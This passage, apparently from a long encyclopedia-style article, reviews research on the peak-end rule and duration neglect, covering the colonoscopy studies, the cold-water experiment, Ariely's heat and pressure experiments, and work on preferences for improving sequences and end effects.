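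According to Shadmehr's (2013) summary of the study, colonoscopy patients felt more pain at the start than at the end, while lithotripsy patients' pain began low and rose. The colonoscopies lasted 4 to 67 minutes and the lithotripsies 18 to 51. The same correlations appeared in both groups, so the pattern does not depend on a particular shape of pain curve.

For colonoscopy, the overall rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of the peak and the end, and at 0.03 with duration. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in overall ratings that each measure can account for, which is about 45% for the peak-end average and almost none for duration. Borsook (2011), in *The problem with retrospective reports*, gives the separate correlations as 0.64 for the peak and 0.44 for the last three minutes. The peak alone therefore accounts for about 41% of the variation between patients,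 and adding the end raises this by only a few percentage points, so more than half of the variation has some other source.

Kahneman (2018), the online text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, shows the pain curves of two of the patients. According to LitCharts, a study guide to his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Patient A's colonoscopy lasted 8 minutes and ended at its most painful point, an 8 out of 10. Patient B's lasted 24 minutes and also reached 8, but the pain eased before the end. Most people who look at the curves think B had the worse time, and the area under B's curve is clearly larger. Yet A rated the procedure worse than B did. Since both patients had the same peak, their peak-end averages differ only because of the end. These two patients were picked from 154 as an illustration, and the comparison assumes that A's 8 was as bad as B's.

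This assumption affects the whole study because the correlations compare different people. Someone inclined to give high numbers will give them both during the procedure and afterwards, which alone would produce a positive correlation. But the 53 patients whose pain an observer estimated gave no numbers of their own until afterwards. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with these patients' later ratings, slightly higher than when patients supplied both, so a patient's habits with numbers cannot explain this correlation.

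The doctors who performed the colonoscopies also rated each patient's overall discomfort, and their ratings correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own. Redelmeier and Kahneman also asked the doctors whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic, and the answers were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken (a correlation of 0.05). So the doctors judged the pain in much the same way as the patients, though they felt none of it. Varey and Kahneman's participants had done the same with their lists of numbers.

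The drugs that the patients received make the finding on duration harder to interpret. The economist George Loewenstein and the behavioural scientist Dan Ariely had criticised Kahneman's conclusions, and the three set out their agreements and disagreements in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000). The two critics point out that only 17% of the colonoscopy patients had no drugs, and that some received Versed, a sedative that disturbs the sense of time. Kahneman answers that the sedation can't have been very deep, since the average peak pain rating was 7.7 out of 10 and the patients responded to a prompt every minute. The ratings of the few patients without drugs also showed no sign of an effect of duration, and neither did the doctors' ratings. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the doctors took the effects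 of the drugs into account. Even so, the doctors' ratings seem to be the best evidence that sedation is not the whole explanation.

### The representative moment

Kahneman and colleagues think that people looking back on an episode construct a "representative moment" and judge the whole episode by how good or bad that moment was. They describe this moment as more like a collage than an accurate memory of one instant. It draws on several distinctive moments, including the peak and the end, but not on the episode's duration, even when people know how long the episode lasted.

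This claim is looser than the formula, which gives two moments equal weight and the others none, whereas a collage could include a bad beginning, a sudden improvement or anything else that stood out. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, treated the peak and the end as one case of a general habit of using selected moments to stand for extended episodes. They suggested a parallel with vision, which seems to describe objects by their edges and other singular points. They also expected the speed at which things get better or worse to matter, and the beginning to dominate some memories.

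In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman places the representative moment within a wider theory. He argues that when people judge a set of things, a typical member comes to mind more easily than the total, and they use it in place of the total. One survey asked different groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, presumably because each group pictured much the same bird. In another study, people who each saw only one set of dinnerware offered $33 for 24 intact pieces, but only $23 for a set with the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, of which 9 were broken. The two sets are related in the same way as 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4, where the longer sequence contains all of the shorter one.

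The analogy explains well why duration drops out, since a typical moment lasts no longer in a long episode than in a short one. It explains less well why the peak and the end should matter most. Kahneman says that the typical member of a set behaves like an average, and an ordinary average of the plates explains the dinnerware prices without any special role for the worst plate or the last one. The special weight of the peak and the end requires a further assumption, such as the one about singular points. Ariely and Loewenstein found the analogies intriguing but wanted more evidence that a single process produced such different findings.

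### What correlations cannot show

The researchers in the colonoscopy study did not control how much each patient's worst moment hurt or how the procedure ended, so something else may have influenced both the pain reports and the later rating. A patient who is frightened of the diagnosis, for example, could feel sharper pain and also judge the examination more harshly afterwards. Ariely and colleagues agree that the most important thing about many experiences may be whatever gave them their meaning, and give the example of remembering "the colonoscopy when they discovered the polyp". Fredrickson (2002), in *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, calls the evidence for the rule "robust, but qualified" and recommends that researchers find out what particular moments mean to people.

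A correlation also can't show that a rating is mistaken. Ariely and colleagues accept that "total pain" is a hard phrase to interpret, and that some participants may have reported how bad the experience typically was. A scale that stops at 10 encourages this reading, because a sum of painful minutes has no natural upper limit. Someone who answers "How painful was it?" by describing the worst moment has given a sensible answer, and need not have forgotten or misjudged anything.

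The early evidence doesn't justify Shadmehr's conclusion, drawn from the 1996 study, that people do not judge a painful episode by its average pain, because episodes with a high peak and a bad ending usually have a high average too. To tell whether people use the average of the peak and the end or the average of the whole episode, researchers need episodes in which the two differ. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (2022), Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues pooled the studies that compare the peak-end rule with its rivals. To find out whether the ending itself changes the rating, researchers have to change the ending and keep everything before it the same. Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman did this in a randomised trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for a short time after half of the examinations.

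## Duration neglect and the experiments that added a milder ending

Duration neglect is the finding that the length of an episode has little or no independent effect on its remembered utility. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) introduced the term in their study of film clips. They attributed the neglect to attention, and did not mean that people forget how long an episode lasted or think its length is unimportant. Someone who looks back on a dental appointment thinks of the moments that stood out, and its length doesn't come to mind unless something prompts it. If this explanation is right, people should take length into account when a question draws their attention to it.

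Rats seem to neglect duration too. Kahneman and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which the fear rats showed after repeated electric shocks depended on the strength of the shocks but not on their duration.

On paper, Varey and Kahneman's participants judged the discomfort sequence 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Researchers can test this with real discomfort by adding a milder stretch to the end of an unpleasant episode and seeing whether people prefer the longer version, although it contains all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Decision theorists call such an option "dominated" because it is worse than the alternative in at least one respect and better in none.

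### Ninety seconds in cold water

Kahneman and colleagues ran this test on 32 male students at the University of California, each paid $10 for an hour. The researchers told them the study was about whether the two hands feel discomfort differently, and that there would be three trials. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most of the students found less painful but still unpleasant. Half of the students had the short trial first. The experimenter warmed the water by switching between two hidden pumps, and the switch made no audible difference.

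During each trial, the students turned a dial that lit up to 14 red lights to show how much discomfort they felt. After each trial, they spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire. The experimenter then asked each student which of the two trials he wanted to repeat as a third, which never took place. Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long one, though none would have if they had wanted to minimise their pain.

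The discomfort readings at 60 seconds were almost the same in both trials, at 8.4 and 8.3. For 21 students, the reading then fell by two points or more as the water warmed in the long trial, from 8.5 to 4.4 on average. Their peak-end average was therefore about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, and 17 of the 21 chose the long one. The other 11 students reported little or no relief, so their peak-end averages were about the same for both trials. They split 6 to 5 in favour of the short trial, which is close to the even split the rule predicts, though 11 people is a small group.

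The researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, in case constant reporting had made the worst and last moments more memorable. Of 37 participants, 24 chose the long trial. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the replication is not strong evidence by itself. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 people chose the long trial.

The students do not seem to have had a good reason for their choice. In interviews, none of them said that he wanted to endure more pain, and none described the last 30 seconds as pleasant. All of them took their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. Relief was stronger after the short trial, so the long one had no advantage there either. Kahneman and colleagues doubted that anyone who chose the long trial would have kept his hand in the tub if the experimenter had offered him a dry towel after 60 seconds. They concluded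 that the students chose the long trial because they disliked the memory of it less.

The students also compared the two trials on scales from −5 to +5. On average, they said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been easier to cope with. They also tended to say it had been less cold at its coldest, although both trials had started at the same temperature. They gave these answers after choosing, so some students may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

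The evidence that the students remembered the durations is weaker than the researchers' summaries suggest. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that most students could judge the relative lengths correctly, and on average they did. But only 17 of the 32 got it right, while six said the long trial was the shorter one and nine reported no difference. Forgetting or misjudging the time could therefore have played some part for nearly half of the group. Better evidence for the attention account is that the students' choices correlated at 0.80 with their comparisons of overall discomfort but only at 0.16 with their comparisons of duration, so knowing which trial was longer made little difference to the choice. One student, after comparing the durations, muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

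The experiment shows that people will choose a dominated option, but Ariely and colleagues agree that this alone does not demonstrate duration neglect. Someone who gave some weight to the extra 30 seconds but more to the milder ending would make the same choice.

### Noise, and choices on paper

Charles Schreiber and Kahneman repeated the test with unpleasant sounds. As Kahneman and colleagues describe it, participants heard two sounds, one right after the other, and said which they would rather hear again later. In one pair, the first sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the second was the same sound followed by four more seconds at a much quieter 66 decibels. Participants significantly preferred the longer sound in pairs of this kind. They made ten such decisions, five of them between a long sound and a short one, and the pattern did not change as they went on.

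Forgetting is a less likely explanation here than in the cold-water experiment, because the two sounds lasted seconds and came one after the other. Participants also chose repeatedly, so those who noticed that they were choosing extra noise could have corrected themselves in later rounds, but as a group they didn't.

People avoid the longer discomfort when the options are described side by side. Kahneman and colleagues report, from unpublished experiments, that participants who chose between a long and a short series of discomfort ratings "almost invariably" chose the short one. Varey and Kahneman's participants, who favoured the longer series, had judged each one separately. In the cold-water experiment, the students compared two overall impressions and weren't told that one trial was the other plus 30 seconds. Kahneman and colleagues give no figures for the unpublished experiments, but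 the result is easy to believe, since few people would choose the same discomfort plus another half minute of it.

### The colonoscopy trial

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested the idea at a Toronto hospital between November 1994 and December 1995. Of the 733 colonoscopy patients they approached, 682 agreed to take part. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, they report that they sealed each patient's instructions in an envelope to keep the staff from treating the two groups differently. The staff opened it only when the instrument had gone as far into the bowel as it would go. For half of the patients, the instructions were to withdraw the instrument as usual. For the others, the doctor let its tip rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, without suction or added air, while everyone in the room stayed in position. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

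The patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. After the drugs had worn off, they rated the total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line and ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences, such as two days in bed with flu.

| | Usual ending (345 patients) | Extended ending (337 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Average pain in the final three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
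| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort, 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients who had the extended ending remembered the colonoscopy slightly more favorably. The half-point difference is about a fifth of the standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006). Of the patients who had the extended ending, 8.3% ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, compared with 14.0% of those who had the usual one.

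The trial is a poor test of whether more pain can leave a better memory, though it is often taken to show this. The examinations in the extended group lasted only about a minute longer on average. Average pain multiplied by average duration comes to about 99 units of pain times minutes with the usual ending and 97 with the extended one. (Multiplying the averages is reasonable because the correlation between pain and duration across patients was only 0.01.) The extra minute must have added some discomfort, but at one or two points of pain it would add only one or two units, and small chance differences in pain during the earlier stages outweighed that. The trial mainly tested whether a gentler ending improves the memory, and found that it does.

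The results also don't distinguish the peak-end rule from the plain average. Based on the figures in the table, the peak-end average was 5.3 for the usual ending and 4.85 for the extended one, a fall of 0.45, while average pain fell by 0.2. Remembered discomfort fell by 0.5, which is closer to the peak-end figure, but patients' ratings varied so much that the true fall could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.9. Across all the patients, remembered discomfort correlated more closely with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or pain in the final three minutes (0.33). Its correlation with duration was 0.10 overall and 0.01 for the roughly one in nine patients who had no anaesthetic.

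The researchers also wanted to know whether patients who remembered the procedure as less unpleasant would be more likely to return for another, since colonoscopy prevents cancer deaths only if people have it. They followed billing records for a median of 5.3 years. In the extended group, 53% of patients returned, compared with 48% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The odds of returning were 18% higher in the extended group, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% lower to 59% higher.

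After the researchers adjusted for three predictors of returning, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the extended ending (confidence interval 2% to 96%). Adjusting was reasonable because, by chance, the group with the usual ending had more patients with a previous colonoscopy (47% against 41%) and more with abnormal findings (54% against 46%), and both kinds of patient were more likely to return anyway. However, the researchers chose the three predictors by keeping the variables that best fit the data, and the adjusted result is barely significant. The whole effect was among patients with few medical reasons to come back, of whom 43% returned after the extended ending and 32% after the usual one. Among the others, the rates were 72% and 71%. The records don't show what doctors had told each patient about needing another examination. The evidence that the ending changed patients' memories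 is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it changed their behavior.

### When duration counts

As a long-term burn patient, Dan Ariely noticed that hospital staff preferred to pull off dressings quickly. He surveyed 18 staff members at a burn centre, and 89% believed that shorter but more intense pain leaves a better memory. Ariely's *Combining Experiences Over Time* (1998) reports two experiments on how intensity and duration combine.

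In one experiment, 20 people rated the pain of a heated probe held against the forearm for 10 or 14 seconds. When the temperature stayed constant at 46°C or above, the four extra seconds made no reliable difference to the ratings. They did make a difference at a constant 45°C, perhaps because some participants felt only warmth at first and pain later. When the temperature varied during the trial, participants rated longer trials as more painful.

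In the other experiment, 40 people put a finger in a vise, which Ariely adjusted to each person's pain threshold. The pressure lasted 10, 20 or 40 seconds and was either constant or changing. Ariely rescaled the ratings so that each person's ratings had a standard deviation of 10. Going from 10 to 40 seconds raised the ratings by 5.5 points when the pressure changed and by 2.4 when it was constant. He suggested that people get used to constant pain, and that this cancels out the effect of the extra time, though he was not sure it could happen within a few seconds.

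The early experiments on duration neglect mostly used steady stimuli, such as plotless films and water at one temperature, conditions in which duration matters least. Still, Ariely's results don't show that people add up their pain, because ratings rose by about half a standard deviation when the duration quadrupled.

Ariely also found that duration had a smaller effect when participants continuously tracked their pain with a cursor. He suspected that they partly based their overall rating on the average of the ratings they had just given. Continuous rating may therefore explain some of the duration neglect in studies that used a dial or a knob. It can't explain all the neglect, because the cold-water replication had no dial and 53 of the patients in the first colonoscopy study gave no ratings during the procedure.

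The question people are asked also affects how much attention they pay to duration. In *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?* (2000), Ariely and Loewenstein found in four parallel studies that people paid more attention to duration when their response depended less on conversational norms or a standard of comparison. Ratings usually depend on both. People who rate a headache as "7" are probably comparing it with other headaches, and they expect the listener to want to know how bad it was, not how many hours it lasted. Asking people how much they would want to be paid to undergo the pain avoids much of this, and their answers depended strongly on duration.

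In a joint comment with Ariely and Loewenstein, Kahneman objected that their design made duration neglect almost impossible. Each participant went through many sequences of different lengths, which he said drew attention to length and could lead participants to infer that the experimenter expected it to matter. In ordinary life, he argued, people evaluate one event at a time. Ariely and Loewenstein replied that their sequences also differed in how they began, rose, fell and ended, so length did not stand out. They added that people make many repeated choices in daily life with durations they know well, such as which route to take home or when to go to the supermarket.

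*Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) casts doubt on both sides' explanations, at least for judgments about other people's discomfort. In the study, 113 students did the task that Varey and Kahneman had used. Each student saw 36 episodes lasting 15 to 50 minutes, so the differences in length were obvious. Some students got the ratings as a list of numbers. Others got a bar graph in a frame with room for 50 minutes, so a 15-minute episode filled only the first three of ten columns. A third group got a list in ten outlined boxes, with unused boxes left empty, to check whether showing the maximum length was enough to change the judgments.

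With the plain list, length made no reliable difference. With the boxes it made a small one. With the graphs, each extra ten minutes made the episode reliably worse. Liersch and McKenzie also worked out which rule best described each student's judgments:

| Format | Adding up | Plain average | Peak and end | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of numbers | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| List in ten boxes | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
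| Graph in a 50-minute frame | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |

Most students who saw the original kind of list took a plain average. Yet when Liersch and McKenzie averaged the judgments of the whole group, the peak-end rule fitted almost as well as the plain average (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). This was largely because of the 19% who followed the peak-end rule. Without them, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.95. When the same numbers appeared in boxes, the majority apparently shifted from averaging to the peak-end rule. Liersch and McKenzie think this shift is probably random variation, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the exact shares of students using each rule.

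A second experiment, with 120 students, showed why the graphs worked. When the frame ended where the episode ended, the share of students who added up the discomfort fell from 33% to 13%, and length again had only a small effect. The students seem to have judged how much of the frame the bars filled, which is equivalent to adding up the discomfort in the 50-minute frame but to averaging it in a frame cut to fit the episode. Most students said they had estimated by eye. So the graphs made the sum as easy to see as the average, without persuading anyone that duration matters.

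These students felt no pain and had nothing to remember, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the cold-water experiment. But one of the founding demonstrations of duration neglect did depend partly on page layout.

### A mistake, or an answer to a different question?

Kahneman and colleagues called choosing the longer cold-water trial a mistake. Ariely and Loewenstein accept that people often leave duration out when they evaluate an experience, but think this is usually the right thing to do. Their reasons are partly the conversational norm and partly how people use memories. Suppose somebody enjoyed a two-hour boat trip and is considering a half-hour one. If the memory of the trip had its length built in, they would have to remove the effect of the two hours before adding the effect of the half hour. It is simpler to remember how good boat trips are and get the length from the timetable.

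Ariely and Loewenstein argue that neglecting duration leads to bad choices only when people don't know how long the next experience will last, can't control its length, and can expect it to last about as long as the previous one. Colonoscopies often don't meet the last condition. Four experts they consulted thought that the length of a patient's last examination does little to predict the length of the next, so a patient who ignores it when deciding whether to have another loses little useful information.

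Kahneman replied that the neglect also appears in choices, where conversational norms shouldn't apply. A month after the first colonoscopy study, the researchers asked 89 of the patients whether they would choose a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray in future, and their answers were almost uncorrelated with how long their colonoscopy had lasted (0.01). But the peak-end average of their pain explained less than 4% of the variation in these choices, so the choices are weak evidence about duration neglect. Kahneman also pointed to the viewers who ranked film clips to keep a future videotape as bearable as possible. Ariely and Loewenstein thought that those viewers might have expected the researchers to decide the length of each clip. Kahneman called this "a strained reading", since the viewers didn't know that the clips existed in two lengths.

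The cold-water experiment is harder for Ariely and Loewenstein to explain away. The experimenter did not tell the students how long either trial was, gave them no control over the length, and promised to repeat the chosen trial exactly, which meets all three of Ariely and Loewenstein's conditions. The students were also choosing what to go through next, not describing an experience to a friend. They got nothing from the extra 30 seconds except a milder memory, which, according to Kahneman and colleagues, they were not deliberately seeking. Choosing the longer trial is hard to see as anything but an error, and the people who saw such options side by side seem to have agreed.

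The remaining disagreement is about how common such situations are. Ariely and Loewenstein believe they are "exceedingly rare" outside the laboratory. Kahneman thinks people constantly choose what they remember liking without comparing the alternatives side by side, so anything missing from the memory is unlikely to affect the choice. All three agree that duration counts when it is the most noticeable feature of an experience, as it can be in a long labour or a daily commute. They also agree that more experiments could not easily settle how often duration is neglected.

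Kahneman and colleagues had already suggested estimating total utility from memory by asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how bad it was on average, then combining the two answers. Since 15 of the 32 students in the cold-water experiment could not say which of two trials had been longer, it would be safer to time the episode with a clock.

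## Improving sequences, trends and the weight of endings

In the cold-water experiment, the longer trial ended better than the short one, but it also got better as it went along. According to the peak-end rule, the students chose it because the water hurt less in the last moments. A rival explanation is that people respond to the direction and speed of change, and a good ending matters because it completes an improvement. The two accounts usually agree, since an experience that ends well has generally been getting better, but they can lead to different advice. A dentist following the peak-end rule would make the last few minutes gentle, while one who thought the trend mattered would do the worst part first and ease off gradually.

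### Position, displacement and velocity

Earlier research had found that people's satisfaction with an outcome depends on its position, or actual level, and its displacement, the difference between that level and a reference level. Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, added velocity, the rate at which the outcome changes over time. If a worker's pay rises from $40,000 to $50,000, the position is $50,000 and the displacement from the old salary is $10,000, however long the rise takes. The velocity is $10,000 a year if it takes one year and $2,000 a year if it takes five. Pain researchers usually call this rate the slope, and a negative slope is an improvement.

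In one of Hsee and Abelson's studies, people played a game in which their chance of winning rose or fell at one of three speeds. Players with rising chances were more satisfied than players with falling ones, and the gap was wider when the change was faster. *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction* (Hsee, Abelson and Salovey, 1991) found in a questionnaire study that velocity, the rate of change, carried more weight when the question described the outcome as a change, when people wanted the outcome for its own sake rather than as a means to something else, and when they controlled it.

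### Choosing a sequence in advance

Economists usually assume that people value later outcomes less. Someone who does should take the best outcome first and the worst last, and should prefer a falling standard of living to a rising one if the total is the same. In *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) surveyed people about pay and found that a majority preferred rising wages to flat or falling ones for an otherwise identical job. This preference costs workers money, because someone who is paid more early can save the extra, earn interest and still spend it later. Loewenstein and Sicherman tested whether wages are a special case, whether people care about changes in what they consume as well as the level, and whether they would switch after hearing the argument for falling wages.

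Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, showed that the same people can want a single good event sooner but prefer to save it for last in a sequence. They asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Most (86%) preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, and 80% of these would rather have the French dinner in one month than in two. But when the choice was between French then Greek and Greek then French, 57% put the French dinner last. The result was similar when the other dinner was at home, where most people would usually eat anyway. Mentioning an ordinary dinner seems to have been enough to make students think of the two evenings as a sequence.

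The preference for improvement also depends on how close together the events are. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an abrasive aunt who cooks badly and another with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first, and 83% did when the consecutive weekends were half a year away. When the weekends were 26 weeks apart, only 52% did. No fixed weighting of earlier and later weekends can produce all three answers. If people prefer to see the aunt first in any two consecutive weekends, the same preference applied week by week implies that they should also see her first when the weekends are 26 weeks apart.

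People also like to spread good events out. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 museum visitors when in a five-weekend period they would rather have a French dinner, and 88% preferred the third weekend to the first. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, 51% preferred the French dinner on the first. If people simply added up the value of each weekend, the lobster dinner should not have changed their preferences, because both options included it.

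To explain this, Loewenstein and Prelec compare each sequence with an even spread of the same total. Let *d*ₜ be the utility that an even spread would have delivered by period *t*, minus the utility that the sequence has actually delivered by then. A positive *d*ₜ means that more than an even share is still to come. The value of a sequence is then

total utility + *β* Σ*d*ₜ + *σ* Σ|*d*ₜ|,

where *β* is positive for people who like improvement and *σ* is negative for people who like an even spread. An earlier version of the question had three weekends. With a home dinner worth 0, a French dinner 1 and a lobster dinner 2, and with *β* = 0.1 and *σ* = −0.2 chosen for illustration, the values are:

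| Three weekends | Σ*d*ₜ | Σ\|*d*ₜ\| | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | −1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Home, French, home | 0 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| French, home, lobster | 1 | 1 | 2.90 |
| Home, French, lobster | 2 | 2 | 2.80 |

People prefer the French dinner in the middle when it is the only treat and at the start when lobster follows. For their preference to change in this way, they must care more about spreading treats out than about having the sequence improve.

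### Why people like improvement

Loewenstein and Prelec list several motives for preferring sequences that improve. Savouring is the pleasure of looking forward to something good, and dread is the pain of waiting for something bad. Both are reasons to schedule an unpleasant event before a pleasant one. People prefer an immediate electric shock to a delayed one, and when researchers asked non-smokers how much they would have to be paid now to smoke a pack of cigarettes, the amount rose with the delay before smoking.

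With adaptation, people get used to the current level and judge the next one against it, so a rising series feels like a string of gains and a falling one like a string of losses. Since people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, the comparison hurts a falling series more than it helps a rising one. A related contrast effect makes a good event seem better after a poor one. Savouring and dread also apply to single events, but adaptation needs a series. Loewenstein and Prelec therefore expected the preference for improvement to be stronger for series than for single events, as it was in the dinner study.

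These choices concern the future, so they cannot establish how people judge an experience that has ended. By their fifth weekend, the museum visitors might have rated their dinners by a different rule from the one that guided their choices. Savouring and dread occur before the event, and adaptation and contrast can change how the event feels. As with John's beer and football match, the ratings of the moments already include such effects, so a person who sees the aunt first may be choosing the higher total utility. A departure from total utility appears only if people go through equally intense moments in a different order and then give a different overall rating.

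### Trends in pain afterwards

The following invented example separates the two accounts. Two procedures each last five minutes, and the patient reports pain every minute.

| Procedure | Pain | Total | Peak-end average | Slope per minute | Mean plus slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early spike | 9, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25 | 6.5 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Slow rise | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 25 | 6.0 | +0.4 | 5.4 |

The slope is that of the best-fitting straight line through the five reports. The last column gives the judged pain predicted by a simple slope model, which adds the slope to the mean. The early spike leaves the worse memory under the peak-end rule, but the slow rise does under the slope model. Giving the slope more or less weight would not change the slope model's order, because the means are equal. Total utility is the same for both episodes.

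Ariely's experiment with a heated probe comes close to this test. Besides the constant temperatures, the 20 participants felt patterns that moved between 45°C and 48°C, including three pairs that delivered the same heat in opposite orders. The ratings below are averages, which Ariely rescaled to centre on 50. The average temperatures are estimates from the shapes of the patterns.

| First half | Second half | Average temperature | Rated pain |
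|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 48°C | Stays at 48°C | about 47.2°C | 58.5 |
| Rises steadily | Reaches 48°C | about 46.5°C | 57.2 |
| Stays at 45°C | Rises to 48°C | about 45.8°C | 54.2 |
| Stays at 48°C | Falls to 45°C | about 47.2°C | 52.8 |
| Falls steadily | Reaches 45°C | about 46.5°C | 43.8 |
| Falls to 45°C | Stays at 45°C | about 45.8°C | 38.5 |

Participants remembered every pattern that ended hot as more painful than its mirror image, by 6 to 16 points. Total heat cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both. Ariely noted that the patterns with hot endings were also rising at the end, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the final level from that of the final trend.

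All six patterns reached 48°C, and the last three all ended at 45°C, so a peak-end rule applied to temperature predicts equal ratings for those three. Their ratings ranged from 38.5 to 52.8. A model based on the slope in the second half does no better, because the pattern that improved during the second half got the worst rating of the three, and the one that had stopped improving got the best. Within each group, the ratings follow the average temperature. The simplest reading is that both the average and the ending counted. However, this reading relies on temperatures because Ariely did not track felt pain in this experiment, and five seconds at 48°C may hurt more at its worst than one second does.

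In the finger-pressure experiment, Ariely tracked felt pain and compared several predictors at once. For the trials in which people gave only an overall rating, the slope in the second half had the largest standardised coefficient, 1.58, against 0.24 for the peak and 0.13 for the final level. A standardised coefficient is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in the predictor while the others stay fixed. Ariely concluded that the rate of change near the end was the most important influence. But coefficients above 1 are often a sign that the predictors overlap heavily, and the estimate for the slope was less certain than the one for the peak (3.5 times its standard error, against 6.7). Loewenstein and Prelec's improvement measure added nothing once the others were included.

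Ariely cites a simulated queue in which Ziv Carmon and Kahneman found that the final level of satisfaction affected the overall rating but the peak did not. These researchers agree that "The whole is different from the sum of its parts", as the subtitle of Ariely and Carmon's 2003 chapter, *Summary assessment of experiences*, puts it. By 2000, Ariely, Kahneman and their colleagues also agreed that people attend to improvement and decline as well as to peak and final values. Alaybek and colleagues later pooled the studies and found that the peak-end effect was stronger than the trend effect.

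### Breaking an experience into parts

At the end of the finger-pressure session, Ariely asked participants to rate the whole hour. Their answers were related to the average of their earlier ratings, not to the pattern. Each person gave only one such answer, so this was weak evidence, but it suggested that trends matter within an episode and much less across several.

*On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000) tested the idea and proposed that people keep an overall evaluation of a finished episode but not its shape, and that they combine several episodes mainly by averaging those evaluations. Suppose people rate an episode halfway between its average enjoyment and its final enjoyment. A play whose enjoyment runs 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 scores 7.75, and the reverse scores 5.25. If intervals divide the play into three acts that people rate separately, the acts of the improving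 version score 4.75, 6.75 and 8.75, an average of 6.75. The declining version averages 6.25. The intervals reduce the gap from 2.5 points to 0.5, although enjoyment at each moment is the same.

In the first experiment, 54 students heard annoying sounds that grew louder, grew quieter, or did one and then the other. All the patterns contained the same amount of noise. In some trials, five-second silences broke up the sound. Students rated the annoyance from 0 to 100:

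| | Sounds that ended by getting louder | Sounds that ended by getting quieter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 81.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 |
| Broken up by silences | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 |

The silences halved the effect of the pattern. In the second experiment, 120 students watched bars on a screen show the value of an imaginary share portfolio rise and fall. The bars either moved smoothly or jumped in five steps over the same time, and the steps also weakened the effect. The silences might have worked by giving the students a rest, but that cannot explain the second result.

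Asking for continuous ratings had a similar effect, reducing the gap for sounds from 27.6 points to 18.5, perhaps because people who report their feelings as they go divide the experience into stages. Studies that collected ratings with a knob or dial may therefore have underestimated the influence of trends. In four further experiments, Ariely and Zauberman (2003), in *Differential partitioning of extended experiences*, found that more breaks led people to weight the parts more equally, and that a break at a high or low point also changed what people expected to come next.

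### Do endings count extra for being last?

Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis argued in 2016 that the final moments of an experience get no disproportionate weight merely because they are final. They reproduced results of the kind that had suggested an end effect, then presented evidence that other processes were responsible. New York Magazine, in an excerpt on NYU Stern's *Professor Tom Meyvis' research on memory and the "end effect"*, went a little further and reported that the effect "may not be real".

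An ending can seem influential even when it gets no extra weight. Adding a milder stretch to a painful episode, as in the cold-water trial, lowers the average pain wherever the stretch falls. An ending can also feel different because of what came before it, through contrast or adaptation. Or people may enjoy something more because they know it is the last. The University of Michigan's *Experiences are better when we know they're about to end* describes an experiment in which Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth gave 52 students a series of chocolates without telling them how many there would be. A chocolate tasted better to students who knew it was the final one. The last moment then has a higher instant utility, which a plain average of the moments would already reflect.

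Average intensity can't explain why people rated Ariely's heat patterns and the sounds very differently when they were reversed, because reversing them left the average unchanged. Contrast is harder to rule out, since 48°C may hurt more after 45°C than before it. But the students who rated the sounds continuously gave moment-by-moment reports that closely followed the intended patterns, so they felt much the same noise in a different order, and their overall ratings still differed by 18.5 points. That is good evidence that order affects the judgment and not only the feeling, though it leaves open whether the last moment or the trend is responsible. To settle that, researchers would need episodes that end at the same level after different trends, with felt intensity recorded throughout.

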